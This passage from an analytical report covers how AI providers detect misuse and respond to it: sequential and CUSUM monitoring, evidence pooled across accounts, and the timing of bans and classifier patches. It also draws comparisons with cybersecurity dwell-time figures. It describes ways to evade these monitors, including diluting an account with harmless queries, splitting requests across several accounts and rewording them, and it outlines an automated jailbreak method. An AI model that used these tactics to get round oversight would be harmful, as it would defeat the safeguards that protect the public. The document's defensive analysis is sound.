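The average of 29 queries is uncomfortably close to the "dozens" that Anthropic assumes a weapon builder needs, which could mean anything from 24 to 96. The number of queries before detection also varies widely. The test flags only about 36% of misusers by the 24th query, 72% by the 40th, and over 90% by the 96th. It would therefore protect well against someone who needs 96 answers but poorly against someone who needs 24.

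The man also keeps getting answers during the enforcement delay. If review and a ban take two days after the 29th query, at five answers a day he has 39 when he loses access, one short of the 40 he needs. At 23 answers a day, he has 75.

A provider could decide faster by accepting more false alarms, but allowing ten times as many lowers the average only from 29 queries to 21. If the classifier instead flagged 50% of malicious queries and still only 2% of innocent ones, the average would fall to about seven.

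The one-in-10,000 false-alarm rate also assumes that every innocent user has a 2% chance of a flag on each query, independently of earlier queries, but real users differ. Suppose a million innocent accounts include 10,000 that belong to specialists, such as virologists, whose queries the classifier flags 20% of the time. The test cannot distinguish these specialists from misusers, so it would flag about 9,500 of them and only about 100 of everyone else. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring deployed models by comparing each new observation with what one would expect given the earlier ones. This might show that a virologist is behaving as usual, but someone who had misused the model from the first day would look the same. The provider would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a verified employer or a reviewer's judgement of what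 they are asking for.

### Accounts that turn malicious later

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but an account that the provider has cleared can still be misused later, either by its owner or by someone who steals it. If the provider kept adding to the same score indefinitely, a long harmless history would delay the detection of later misuse. After 1,000 harmless queries, the average score would be about −153, and it would take more than 500 malicious queries to bring it back to zero.

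The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + change after this query)

An innocent user's CUSUM score stays near zero most of the time, however long he has had the account. With the flag rates and upper threshold from the example, CUSUM raises an alarm about 31 queries after misuse begins on a quiet account, so the thief gains almost nothing from the owner's good record. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM within a conversation and credits it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page.

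However, because the provider never stops testing, every innocent account will eventually set off a false alarm. In this example, a false alarm occurs about once in 140,000 queries, or every 20 years for someone who sends 20 a day. A provider with a million such accounts would still get about 140 false alarms a day, more than the 100 cases that the review team in the earlier example could handle.

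To cut the delay well below 31 queries, the provider needs better flags, because a better rule for adding up the same flags wouldn't help much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect when a model starts making things up, notes that at any given false-alarm rate, no detector can get below a certain delay, and that CUSUM approaches this limit when false alarms are rare.

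CUSUM also depends on scores that rise when misuse begins. An audit in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a monitor of this kind raised alarms in 12% of conversations with a successful jailbreak and in 15% of the others, so it did worse than chance on those attacks.

### Choosing what to remember

Harmless queries lower the score in both methods, so an attacker who also uses his account for ordinary work is harder to catch. With the flag rates in the example, his score does not tend to rise if only a third of his queries are malicious. A monitor that reads only the most recent queries has a similar problem, because ordinary queries replace the suspicious ones in what it reads.

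Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history, however old they were, and had a language model judge them together. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 queries. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, had an AUC of 86% with this method, up from 71% for single prompts. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 76% to 79%. The researchers suggest that stronger models gain more because they are better at reasoning over many prompts at once.

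This makes dilution less effective but doesn't defeat it. As the simulated attackers mixed in more innocent queries, the monitor flagged more innocent users for each attacker it caught. If an honest user has a long history, some of their 30 most suspicious prompts may look bad when a model reads them without the hundreds of ordinary ones around them.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes keeping a record of what each account has obtained. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and a language model checks the answers in each session against the lists. The provider flags an account once the account has obtained a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Repeated answers and harmless sessions don't change the record.

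In a test with 336 cases, this method caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% when the same language model judged each session separately. When the model judged sessions separately, 96.2% of the cases it flagged were real attacks, and its precision was almost as high with the account record.

The record tracks how far the attacker has got, so it corresponds more closely than a count of flags to *n*, the number of useful answers he needs. But it covers only attacks that the experts have thought of and broken down in advance. A record that never shrinks could also build up against an honest specialist over several years, and the test was too small to show how often this would happen.

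### Linking accounts

All these methods assume that the provider knows which queries come from the same person. If the man who needs forty answers collects them from one account, the sequential test has a 72% chance of flagging it by the fortieth. If he uses five accounts and gets eight answers from each, the test has about a 5% chance of flagging at least one of them. A cap on queries per account would not stop him either if he can stay below it on all five.

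The provider can try to recognise that the accounts are working on the same task. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this for cyberattacks while users wait for their answers. It first gives each request a suspicion score, then groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they look like parts of one attack. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

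The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that judged each conversation separately. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55% at the same error rate. A more sensitive setting of the researchers' monitor caught 85% of attacks and reduced their measure of time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, but it disrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations.

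These error rates are too high for a large provider. At 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. The advantage over the ordinary monitor also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The study counts an attack as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. After one refusal, an attacker may still complete the rest of the project, unless the provider uses the flag to find and close the attacker's other accounts.

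Six red-teamers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions of it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay its detection, so the researchers changed the monitor to search related groups together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under new identities. Someone who copies a popular jailbreak from a forum would probably leave similar traces.

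An attacker who varies their requests enough leaves fewer traces, and many unrelated people may send similar requests for innocent reasons. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that without a reliable way to link identities, pooling evidence across accounts cannot both withstand persistent attackers and spare innocent users.

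## From a flag to a ban or a patch

A flag doesn't stop misuse until the provider acts on it. The man in the opening example got ten of his twenty-five answers in the two days between the first flag and the ban, and his jailbreak kept working for five more days.

### Where the time goes

The enforcement delay has five stages. In triage, the provider decides which flags to look at first. It then confirms that the misuse is real, decides what to do, carries out the decision and spreads the change to every product and partner through which it sells the model. The two days from flag to ban and the seven from flag to patch might divide up like this:

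| Stage | Ban on the account | Patch for the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 23 hours in the queue | 23 hours in the queue |
| Confirmation | 1 hour to read the conversation | 25 hours to reproduce the jailbreak and try variants |
| Decision | 20 hours | 24 hours |
| Execution | A minute to close the account | 3 hours to retrain and test a classifier |
| Spread | 4 hours | 93 hours |
| Total | 2 days | 7 days |

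The three hours for retraining are close to what Anthropic measured in a test, and the other figures are invented. With these numbers, retraining twice as fast would bring the patch only an hour and a half sooner. If someone were always on duty to look at new flags, both the ban and the patch would come almost a day sooner. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

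The last stage takes time because customers also reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own products, on July 1, and the company promised to restore it on the three cloud services as quickly as possible. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check that its classifiers work equally well on each. An attacker who can switch platforms keeps access until the last one is patched. If the patch takes one day on the provider's own platform and two and four days on its partners', the attacker has access for four days, even though the average patch time is 2.3 days.

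Providers publish little about these delays. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, but it gives no time from flag to ban. At 14 minutes a case, as in the earlier queue example, reviewing 7,900 cases a day would take about 230 people working eight-hour days, so many of the bans were probably automatic. Some may also have been unrelated to dangerous requests, since Anthropic can ban people for using Claude from a country it does not serve. Even if the company published an average delay for all these bans, readers could infer little from it about how long a suspected weapon builder keeps his account.

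### What each response leaves open

A provider can throttle an account (limit how many answers it gets) or suspend it while someone investigates. The provider can also ban the user, report them to the authorities, patch the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

| Response | Time to take effect | Can the provider undo it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Almost none | Easily | A slower supply of answers |
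| Suspension | Almost none | Easily, but the user loses the time | Other accounts and the jailbreak |
| Ban | Almost none | Yes, on appeal | Other accounts and the jailbreak |
| Referral | Days or longer | Hardly, once police act | The account, unless the provider also closes it |
| Patch | Days to months | Yes, by adjusting the classifier again | New jailbreaks |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Slowly, in the one case so far | Other companies' models |

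Throttling and suspension are useful because the provider can apply them before it is sure. If it had throttled the man to one answer a day at the first flag, he would have had seventeen answers when the ban came instead of twenty-five. If it had suspended him, he would have had fifteen. But if only one in ten flagged users is a misuser, suspending all ten for two days means the nine innocent users lose a total of eighteen days of access. Throttling would let most of them keep working, though more slowly.

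A ban is harder on innocent users because they have to appeal. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. The share of bans that were mistaken may be higher than 0.1%, because someone who can open another account in two minutes has little reason to appeal.

Patching a classifier has no effect on customers whose traffic it doesn't check. Anthropic exempts vetted users with a legitimate need, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Someone who steals an exempt customer's key doesn't need a jailbreak to get past the classifier, so only closing that customer's access will stop the thief.

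CNAS lists two options between patching a model and withdrawing it. The provider can repair the safeguards more broadly, or limit access to people whose identity it has verified. Limiting access works only if the provider can already verify people when the emergency comes, which Anthropic could not do when it had to suspend Fable 5. CNAS says the government issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The model stayed offline for nineteen days, longer than Anthropic's upper estimate of ten days for adjusting a classifier, but Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government.

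### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

In November 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed quick repair as an alternative to building a defence that nobody can break. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of their release. The researchers asked how well a provider could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example.

Suppose a provider finds a conversation in which someone got a harmful answer by writing the request in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The provider gives the example to a language model, which summarises the trick and applies it to many other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation, and made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak. The provider mixes the results with harmless messages and trains its classifier to tell them apart. It then sets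 the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many messages as before.

The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models. After one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions, such as requests in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after 1,000 attempts at proliferation. They also had a language model write text patterns for the system to block, which worked well against the original kinds of attack but noticeably worse against altered ones.

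If one example of an attack is enough to develop a patch, a provider has less reason to leave the attacker's account open while it studies the method. It can suspend the account and start on the patch with the conversation it already has.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported testing the same approach on about 16,000 prompts people had written to attack its classifiers. The company sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one to two hours, though deploying it could take days.

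This test is more realistic than one with six prepared kinds of jailbreak, because the later prompts are what people actually tried next. But those people were attacking the old classifier, so the result shows only how many of their existing attacks would have stopped working. A real attacker would see that a prompt had failed and change it. About 42 of the roughly 8,000 later prompts still worked, and someone with a long project needs only one good method. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how a provider retrains its classifier may be able to design jailbreaks around the procedure.

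The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more blocked question in every 28. Anthropic thinks it could probably prevent this by adding harmless biology questions to the training data. If it did not, and every patch added 3.6 percentage points, the rate would reach about 36% after five patches, including this one.

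The patch for Fable 5 had a similar drawback. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the model's successor in September, says the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction came from improving the classifier, and part came from relaxing the rules to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities.

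Retraining and evaluation take less than three hours, but Anthropic estimates one to ten days for a rapid response. Caution probably explains some of the difference. By February 2026, Anthropic generally had outside hackers attack a significantly changed classifier system before putting it into service. This testing protects honest users and makes the patch less likely to open a new weakness, but the old weakness stays open in the meantime. Anthropic's speed also depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good the answers it produces are, what the repair would cost and how much it would disturb ordinary users.

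### The share of days on which a jailbreak works

Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten depends on how fast it patches them and how often new ones appear. If a public jailbreak works for *m* days on average before the patch, and the next appears *k* days after the patch, then

share of days open = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

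The table shows how large *k* must be for the forecast to hold.

| Days a jailbreak works (*m*) | Days until the next, for one day in five | Days until the next, for one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |

In the first row, someone who needs five days of access has to wait for five separate openings, which takes 25 to 50 days on average. He has to find a new jailbreak each time, and the provider has more time to notice him. In the last row, the share of open days is the same, but he can finish within a single opening. A program that can collect all its answers in a day needs only one open day in either case. If each day independently has a 10–20% chance of being open, the first open day comes after five to ten days on average.

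The estimate of one to ten days for a patch starts when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak. People may have been using it for some time by then, so the windows may be longer than the estimate.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared the forecast with what had happened. It had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for its protected models since May 2025, so as far as it knew, the share of open days was zero. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks it learned of privately, from its bounty programme and other outside testers, and it was still working on the latest one. The forecast seems to have held because nobody published a jailbreak. If a tester had posted a method online instead of claiming a bounty of up to $45,000, it could have stayed usable for a long time.

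Anthropic may also have missed some jailbreaks. It pays outside firms to search hidden parts of the internet, and it admits that when they find nothing in private forums, they may have failed to get in. According to the same report, Anthropic had given offline monitoring a lower priority in this area because the results were not actionable enough. That makes it harder to notice someone who found a jailbreak on their own and told nobody.

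Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company did not run its bioweapon classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Anthropic thinks a weapon builder needs only dozens of queries.

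This does not contradict the forecast, which concerns jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. Most of the exchanges were presumably ordinary work, and the models, which are trained to refuse dangerous requests, may have refused some of the others. But Anthropic regards an outage that lets harmful answers through as worse than a universal jailbreak in circulation. The biology classifiers were off for these contractors for eleven months, including when the company published its February assessment.

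New jailbreaks may also become more frequent, which would reduce *k*. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find. It starts with harmful prompts that the model refuses and distorts the text until some get through. It then gradually removes the distortion while improving the attack text, using the share of prompts that succeed as a guide. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. According to CNAS, the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. The institute works with developers, but a criminal group with a similar method would have no reason to report what it found.

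### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A provider with several unpatched jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first. In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores each cybersecurity jailbreak on four axes. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | The answers match or greatly speed up an expert's work |
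| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If there is no capability gain, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. The provider can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level if a jailbreak would take a long time to patch, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another open weakness.

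The draft sets no deadlines. Anthropic has promised only to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one being used to cripple power grids or banks. In 2025, Anthropic gave itself 30 days to investigate and act on any change that could seriously weaken its safety argument. Clymer and colleagues likewise allow their hypothetical developer a month.

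A provider could derive deadlines from the levels. Suppose each level is four times as serious as the one below and harm builds up steadily. To allow the same total harm from every jailbreak, the provider would have to make each level's deadline a quarter of the one for the level below. If it allows one day at level 4, it can allow 4 days at level 3, 16 at level 2 and 64 at level 1.

For a step harm, the patch would also have to be ready before the attacker finishes. The man in the example needs eight days, and detecting him takes three, which leaves five days for the patch even if the jailbreak is only at level 1. If he gets ten answers a day, that leaves one day for the patch.

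An agreed scale might not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, because the two sides disagreed about the facts that go into the score. Anthropic's own test results would put the capability gain at or near zero and the jailbreak at or near level 0, while the government responded as if it were far more serious. CNAS therefore wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to set up a process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and assessing its severity. CNAS's proposed axes are similar, but they replace ease of weaponisation with whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long conversations and tasks by AI agents.

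The score can also change quickly. A jailbreak known only to one trusted tester scores zero on discoverability, which might put it at level 1 with a deadline of 64 days. If someone posts it on a forum on day 30, it could move to level 3, leaving the provider four days instead of 34. The provider could easily meet the new deadline if it had already built and tested the patch, but not if it had put off the work because the jailbreak was still secret.

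## How cybersecurity measures detection and response time

For more than a decade, cybersecurity firms have published figures on how long intruders stay in a company's network before anyone notices. Their experience is useful to AI providers partly because it shows how the average time can fall without defenders getting any better.

### Where each clock starts and stops

Suppose an intruder logs into a company's network with a stolen password at 9:00 on Monday. He gets into a second computer at 9:29. The security team notices him at 9:00 on Thursday and locks him out at 15:00.

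| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | The intruder gets into the first machine | He reaches another machine | 29 minutes |
| Dwell time | The intruder gets in | Someone discovers him | 3 days |
| Mean time to detect | The intrusion begins | The security team detects it | 3 days |
| Mean time to respond | The team detects the intrusion | The team contains it | 6 hours |

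The last two measures are averages over many incidents, and this incident adds three days and six hours to them, respectively. Companies can choose different start and end points for both. If this company measured detection time from the first suspicious event in its logs, and that event was an odd file transfer at 8:50 on Thursday, it would record ten minutes instead of three days. Response time might end when an analyst first acts, when the intruder loses access, or when the last damaged machine works again.

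Dwell time corresponds to an AI provider's detection delay, not its exposure window, because dwell time ends at detection, while the intruder keeps access until the security team locks them out. Mean time to respond corresponds to the average enforcement delay if it is measured up to the lockout. Breakout time is closer to the time to uplift because both measure the attacker's progress, but it covers only one step of an attack. Time-to-compromise models try to estimate how long an attacker needs to reach the target.

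### Fourteen days and twenty-nine minutes

Mandiant, a consulting firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median dwell time, or time from break-in to discovery, was 14 days. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*, the median was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of intrusion had a median dwell time of 122 days.

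Dwell time also depends on who discovers the intruder. For 2024, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a median of 10 days when the organisation found the intrusion itself, 26 when an outsider reported it and 5 when the attacker revealed it. For 2025, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) gives about 9 days when the organisation found the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it.

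Both of those medians fell by about a day, and organisations found 52% of the intrusions themselves, up from 43%, yet the overall median rose by three days. An overall median can rise even when the median of each group falls. Suppose that in one year a company discovers three intrusions itself, after 2, 10 and 12 days, and hears of three others from outsiders, after 3, 26 and 30 days. The next year the figures are 2, 9 and 19 days for the first group and 5, 25 and 60 for the second. Each group's median falls by a day, while the median of all six rises from 11 to 14. Mandiant's figures may have a different explanation, such as a change in the cases where the attacker gave notice, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

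CrowdStrike sells security software and watches its customers' systems for intruders. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. The average for 2024 was 48 minutes, according to ZeroUno's *Global Threat Report 2026*. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, equivalent to a 40% drop in time. In its announcement, CrowdStrike mentions intelligence on more than 280 named adversaries but does not give the number of intrusions behind the average.

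The 29-minute figure may already be out of date for some attackers. In an interview for *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), a CrowdStrike executive described an AI agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

Mandiant also measures how long it takes one criminal group to pass its access to another. The median fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, often because the first group now installs the second group's software. The second group may not start work that quickly. In one case described by Help Net Security, its earliest hands-on activity came about 70 minutes after the first infection. These hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations.

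We can't subtract 29 minutes from 14 days to get the defenders' delay, because the two figures come from samples that differ too much. Mandiant's figures cover only organisations that had an incident serious enough to investigate. They leave out companies that stop an intruder in an hour and never call Mandiant, so the published dwell time is longer than the typical one. CrowdStrike monitors its customers continuously, and its average covers only criminals, not spies.

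Both firms also sell help with intrusions, so they benefit when customers worry about them. Their figures may still be right, but the firms decide what to count and which results to headline. Official statistics from compulsory breach reports would be a useful check because the sample would not depend on which firm a victim hired, though they would still omit breaches that nobody had noticed.

### How the averages mislead

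If an investigator handles nine intrusions with dwell times of 1, 3, 6, 10, 14, 21, 35, 140 and 400 days, the median is 14 days but the mean is 70, because the two longest account for 540 of the 630 days. The median describes what a typical victim experiences. But if spies copy documents every day they are inside, the total harm depends on the mean, and an estimate based on the median would miss most of it.

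Now suppose two more intruders are still in their victims' networks, one after 200 days and the other after 500. Nobody has detected them, so they are missing from both figures. With them included, the median of all eleven would be 21 days. The mean would be at least 121 days, and we could not calculate it exactly until both intrusions ended.

If the investigator finds these two the following year, her published dwell time will probably rise, even though she has become better at finding intruders. This could explain some of the increase in Mandiant's median. Its 2025 figures include cases involving Brickstorm, a hidden program that gives attackers a way back in. The average dwell time in these cases was 393 days, so many of the intruders must have got in before 2025. The 2025 figures therefore partly reflect failures of detection in earlier years.

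Statisticians call a case *censored* when they know only that it has lasted at least a certain time. An AI provider has censored cases whenever it has flagged an account but not yet decided what to do about it. If it closed six cases after one day each and four others are still open after ten days, the average for closed cases is one day, while the average for all ten is at least 4.6 days. The provider can correct for the open cases because it knows they exist, but it cannot do the same for misusers it has never flagged.

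Dwell time can also fall because attackers reveal themselves. If the investigator gets the same nine cases again, plus four in which an extortionist demands money after five days, the median drops from 14 days to 6, although nobody detected anything faster. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, 44% of Mandiant's victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The growth of extortion may therefore explain part of the long fall from 146 days, but we would need each year's figures by type of attack to know how much.

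Attackers announced their own attacks in 14% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Ransomware made up 13% of the investigations, so announcements by ransomware groups accounted for about 6% of the total. Most of the other announcements presumably came from extortionists who stole data without locking it.

Breakout time also leaves out intruders whom the defenders remove from the first machine before they break out, and slow intruders are the easiest to remove in time. Suppose three intruders would break out after 10, 30 and 80 minutes, an average of 40. If the defenders improve and begin removing every intruder after an hour, only the first two break out, and the average falls to 20 minutes even though the attackers are no faster.

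Other intruders do their damage without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who persuade employees over the phone to give up their logins, then take data directly from the company's online services. One group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Such an attack has no breakout time to measure, so these fast thefts would not lower the average.

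### What AI providers could publish

If a provider bans a million spammers after ten minutes and a hundred suspected weapon builders after 30 days, the median time to a ban is ten minutes and the mean is about 14 minutes. Separate figures for each kind of misuse would show the 30-day delay.

For each kind, the provider could publish the share of misusers who still had access after an hour, a day, a week and a month. This share is *S*(*t*), which determines whether a step harm happens. In six of the investigator's nine cases, the intruder was still undiscovered after eight days, which is how long the man in the opening example needs to get his forty answers. The median of 14 days and the mean of 70 don't show this. The provider should also say how many cases are still open, and publish old and new figures side by side when it changes what it counts. CrowdStrike's threat-hunting report used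 to cover intrusions run by hand, but this year it added automated attacks, which makes it harder to compare with earlier editions.

Providers could also report misuse they found themselves separately from misuse they heard about from victims, police, researchers or other companies. The outside reports show what the provider's own monitoring missed, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Like extortionists, some misusers announce themselves, in their case by posting a jailbreak online soon after they find it. If a provider counts those jailbreaks with the ones it had to discover, its detection will look faster than it is.

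Outside reports can help a provider estimate how many misusers it has missed. If outsiders report 20 misusers and the provider had already caught 15 of them, this suggests that it catches about 75% of misusers. If it has caught 300 in total, there were probably about 400, so it missed around 100, including the five that outsiders reported. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method is reliable only if the misusers outsiders notice are as easy for the provider to catch as the rest. A careful attacker is likely to escape both, so the true number is probably higher.

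To measure the detection delay, a provider has to find the first harmful answer, which may be much older than the first flag. Once a reviewer confirms a case, the provider should search the account's earlier conversations, if it still has them, preferably with the classifier that detected the case. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of stored logs are too short to show how intruders who stayed for 393 days got in. Anthropic set a 30-day storage period for Fable 5. With that limit, a provider would record the three longest of the investigator's nine cases as 30 days each, and the mean would fall from 70 days to 16. It should report such cases as "at least 30 days".

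### What an AI provider sees and what it misses

In some ways, an AI provider can measure these delays better than a network owner can. The provider can record every request, while a network owner may have no monitoring software on the devices where an intruder hides. Intruders also delete logs and alter file dates, whereas someone who misuses a model through an ordinary account can't delete the provider's records of their conversations.

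But the start of misuse is harder to define than the start of an intrusion. A login with a stolen password is unauthorised whatever the intruder does next, whereas most misusers of AI models open their own accounts and may begin with questions that anyone could ask. Even when Pramod and colleagues had language models label whole sessions, the labels often differed on where the harm began. Two providers with identical records could report different detection delays if only one counts preparatory questions as misuse.

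The North Korean IT workers may be the closest parallel to AI misuse in Mandiant's figures. Like AI users, they have access that someone granted them, and much of what they do looks like ordinary work. Their median dwell time was 122 days, so AI misuse may go undetected for much longer than the 14-day median. However, AI providers may be able to detect misuse sooner than employers can, because they can at least run a classifier over everything a user asks, while an employer rarely reads everything an employee types.

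The larger difference is that an AI provider seldom sees the victim. Almost half of Mandiant's clients learned of the intrusion from an outsider or the attacker, and a company with locked files knows something has happened. An AI provider may see a user ask for a persuasive email without ever learning whether anyone sent it or lost money. Because AI providers get so few outside reports, a much larger share of misuse may be missing from their statistics, and even a precise exposure window is a poor measure of the harm done during it.

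Cybersecurity investigators could supply some of these outcomes. Mandiant has found malware that queries a language model while running on a victim's computer. If the model belongs to a provider that keeps logs, the investigator can tell the provider when the malware ran, and the provider can look for matching queries. If they find a match, they could work out how long the attacker had been using the model before reaching the victim, and how long the attacker kept access afterwards.

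## Modeling the race between attacker and defender

A provider that has measured its own delays can estimate how often a misuser will finish before he loses access. The simplest estimate treats every quantity as fixed. The provider then wins if

detection delay + *d* < *n*/*r*

This is the comparison from the opening example, where five days was shorter than eight. Real delays vary, so a more realistic model gives the attacker a probability of success instead of a guaranteed win or loss.

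### When every delay is fixed

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, set out the same rule for computer networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998). He writes it as *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long a protection holds, *D* is the time to detect an attack and *R* is the time to respond. In one of his examples, thieves rob a jewellery shop, and detection and response together take 121 seconds. If the window breaks at once, the thieves have 121 seconds to steal before the police arrive, but if the glass holds for longer than that, the police arrive before they get in.

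For AI misuse, *n*/*r* takes the place of *P* and is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. Schwartau thought the same of protection for networks, so he advised companies to work on detecting and responding faster.

Fast detection is not enough if the response is slow. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, give the example of a co-pilot who hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2014 and reported the hijacking to ground control himself. The Swiss air force did not start work until 8 a.m., so he landed in Geneva at 6:02 without a Swiss escort.

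Nuclear security has a more detailed version of the rule. In 1977, Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories introduced *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method that could run on a pocket calculator. It estimates the chance that guards learn of an intruder while they still have time to stop him. In *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, Bennett and Sasser (1978) work through an example in which a saboteur passes three sensors on his way to a vital component. The guards need four minutes on average to reach him, and an alarm has a 90% chance of getting through to them.

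| Sensor | Chance of detecting him | Minutes he still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera outside the building | 30% | 7.6 |
| Outer door | 97% | 3.6 |
| Inner door | 97% | 0.1 |

The guards have only a 35% chance of stopping him. Two of the sensors almost never miss, but they usually raise the alarm too late. The outer door adds about eight percentage points, because the guards are sometimes quicker than average or the saboteur slower, and the inner door adds nothing. If the camera detects him 80% of the time, the guards' chance rises to 75%. If the guards instead take two minutes to respond, the chance rises to 91%, because an alarm at the outer door is then early enough.

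Security engineers use the term *critical detection point* for the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time to stop an intruder, and the idea also applies to AI misuse. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers, gets ten a day and keeps his account for two days after a flag. He receives 20 answers in those two days, so a flag stops him from finishing only if it comes before his 30th answer. A classifier that reliably recognises the project at query 35 is too late, because he can get the remaining answers before he loses the account.

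### When detection is a matter of chance

Now suppose that answers arrive at random times, *r* a day on average, and that the provider detects the attacker at a constant rate of *m* per day and bans him at once. The chance that the next answer arrives in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *r*e^(−*rt*) d*t*, and the chance that the provider has not detected him by then is e^(−*mt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over all times gives the chance that the next answer comes before detection:

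∫ *r*e^(−*rt*) e^(−*mt*) d*t* = *r* / (*r* + *m*)

Because both rates are constant, the race starts afresh after each answer. He has to win it *n* times in a row, so

chance of success = (*r* / (*r* + *m*))^*n*

If an attacker gets ten answers a day and the provider detects such attackers at a rate of 0.5 a day, he has a 95.2% chance of getting the next answer before the provider detects him. His chance of getting 50 answers before detection is 8.7%.

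Some evidence supports a constant success rate for attackers. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, analysed experiments in which people tried to break into computer systems. They divided an attack into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. In the standard phase, the times between successful breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant rate would produce. They expected few successes in the other two phases. For AI misuse, the formula therefore fits an attacker who already has a working jailbreak better than one who is still looking for one.

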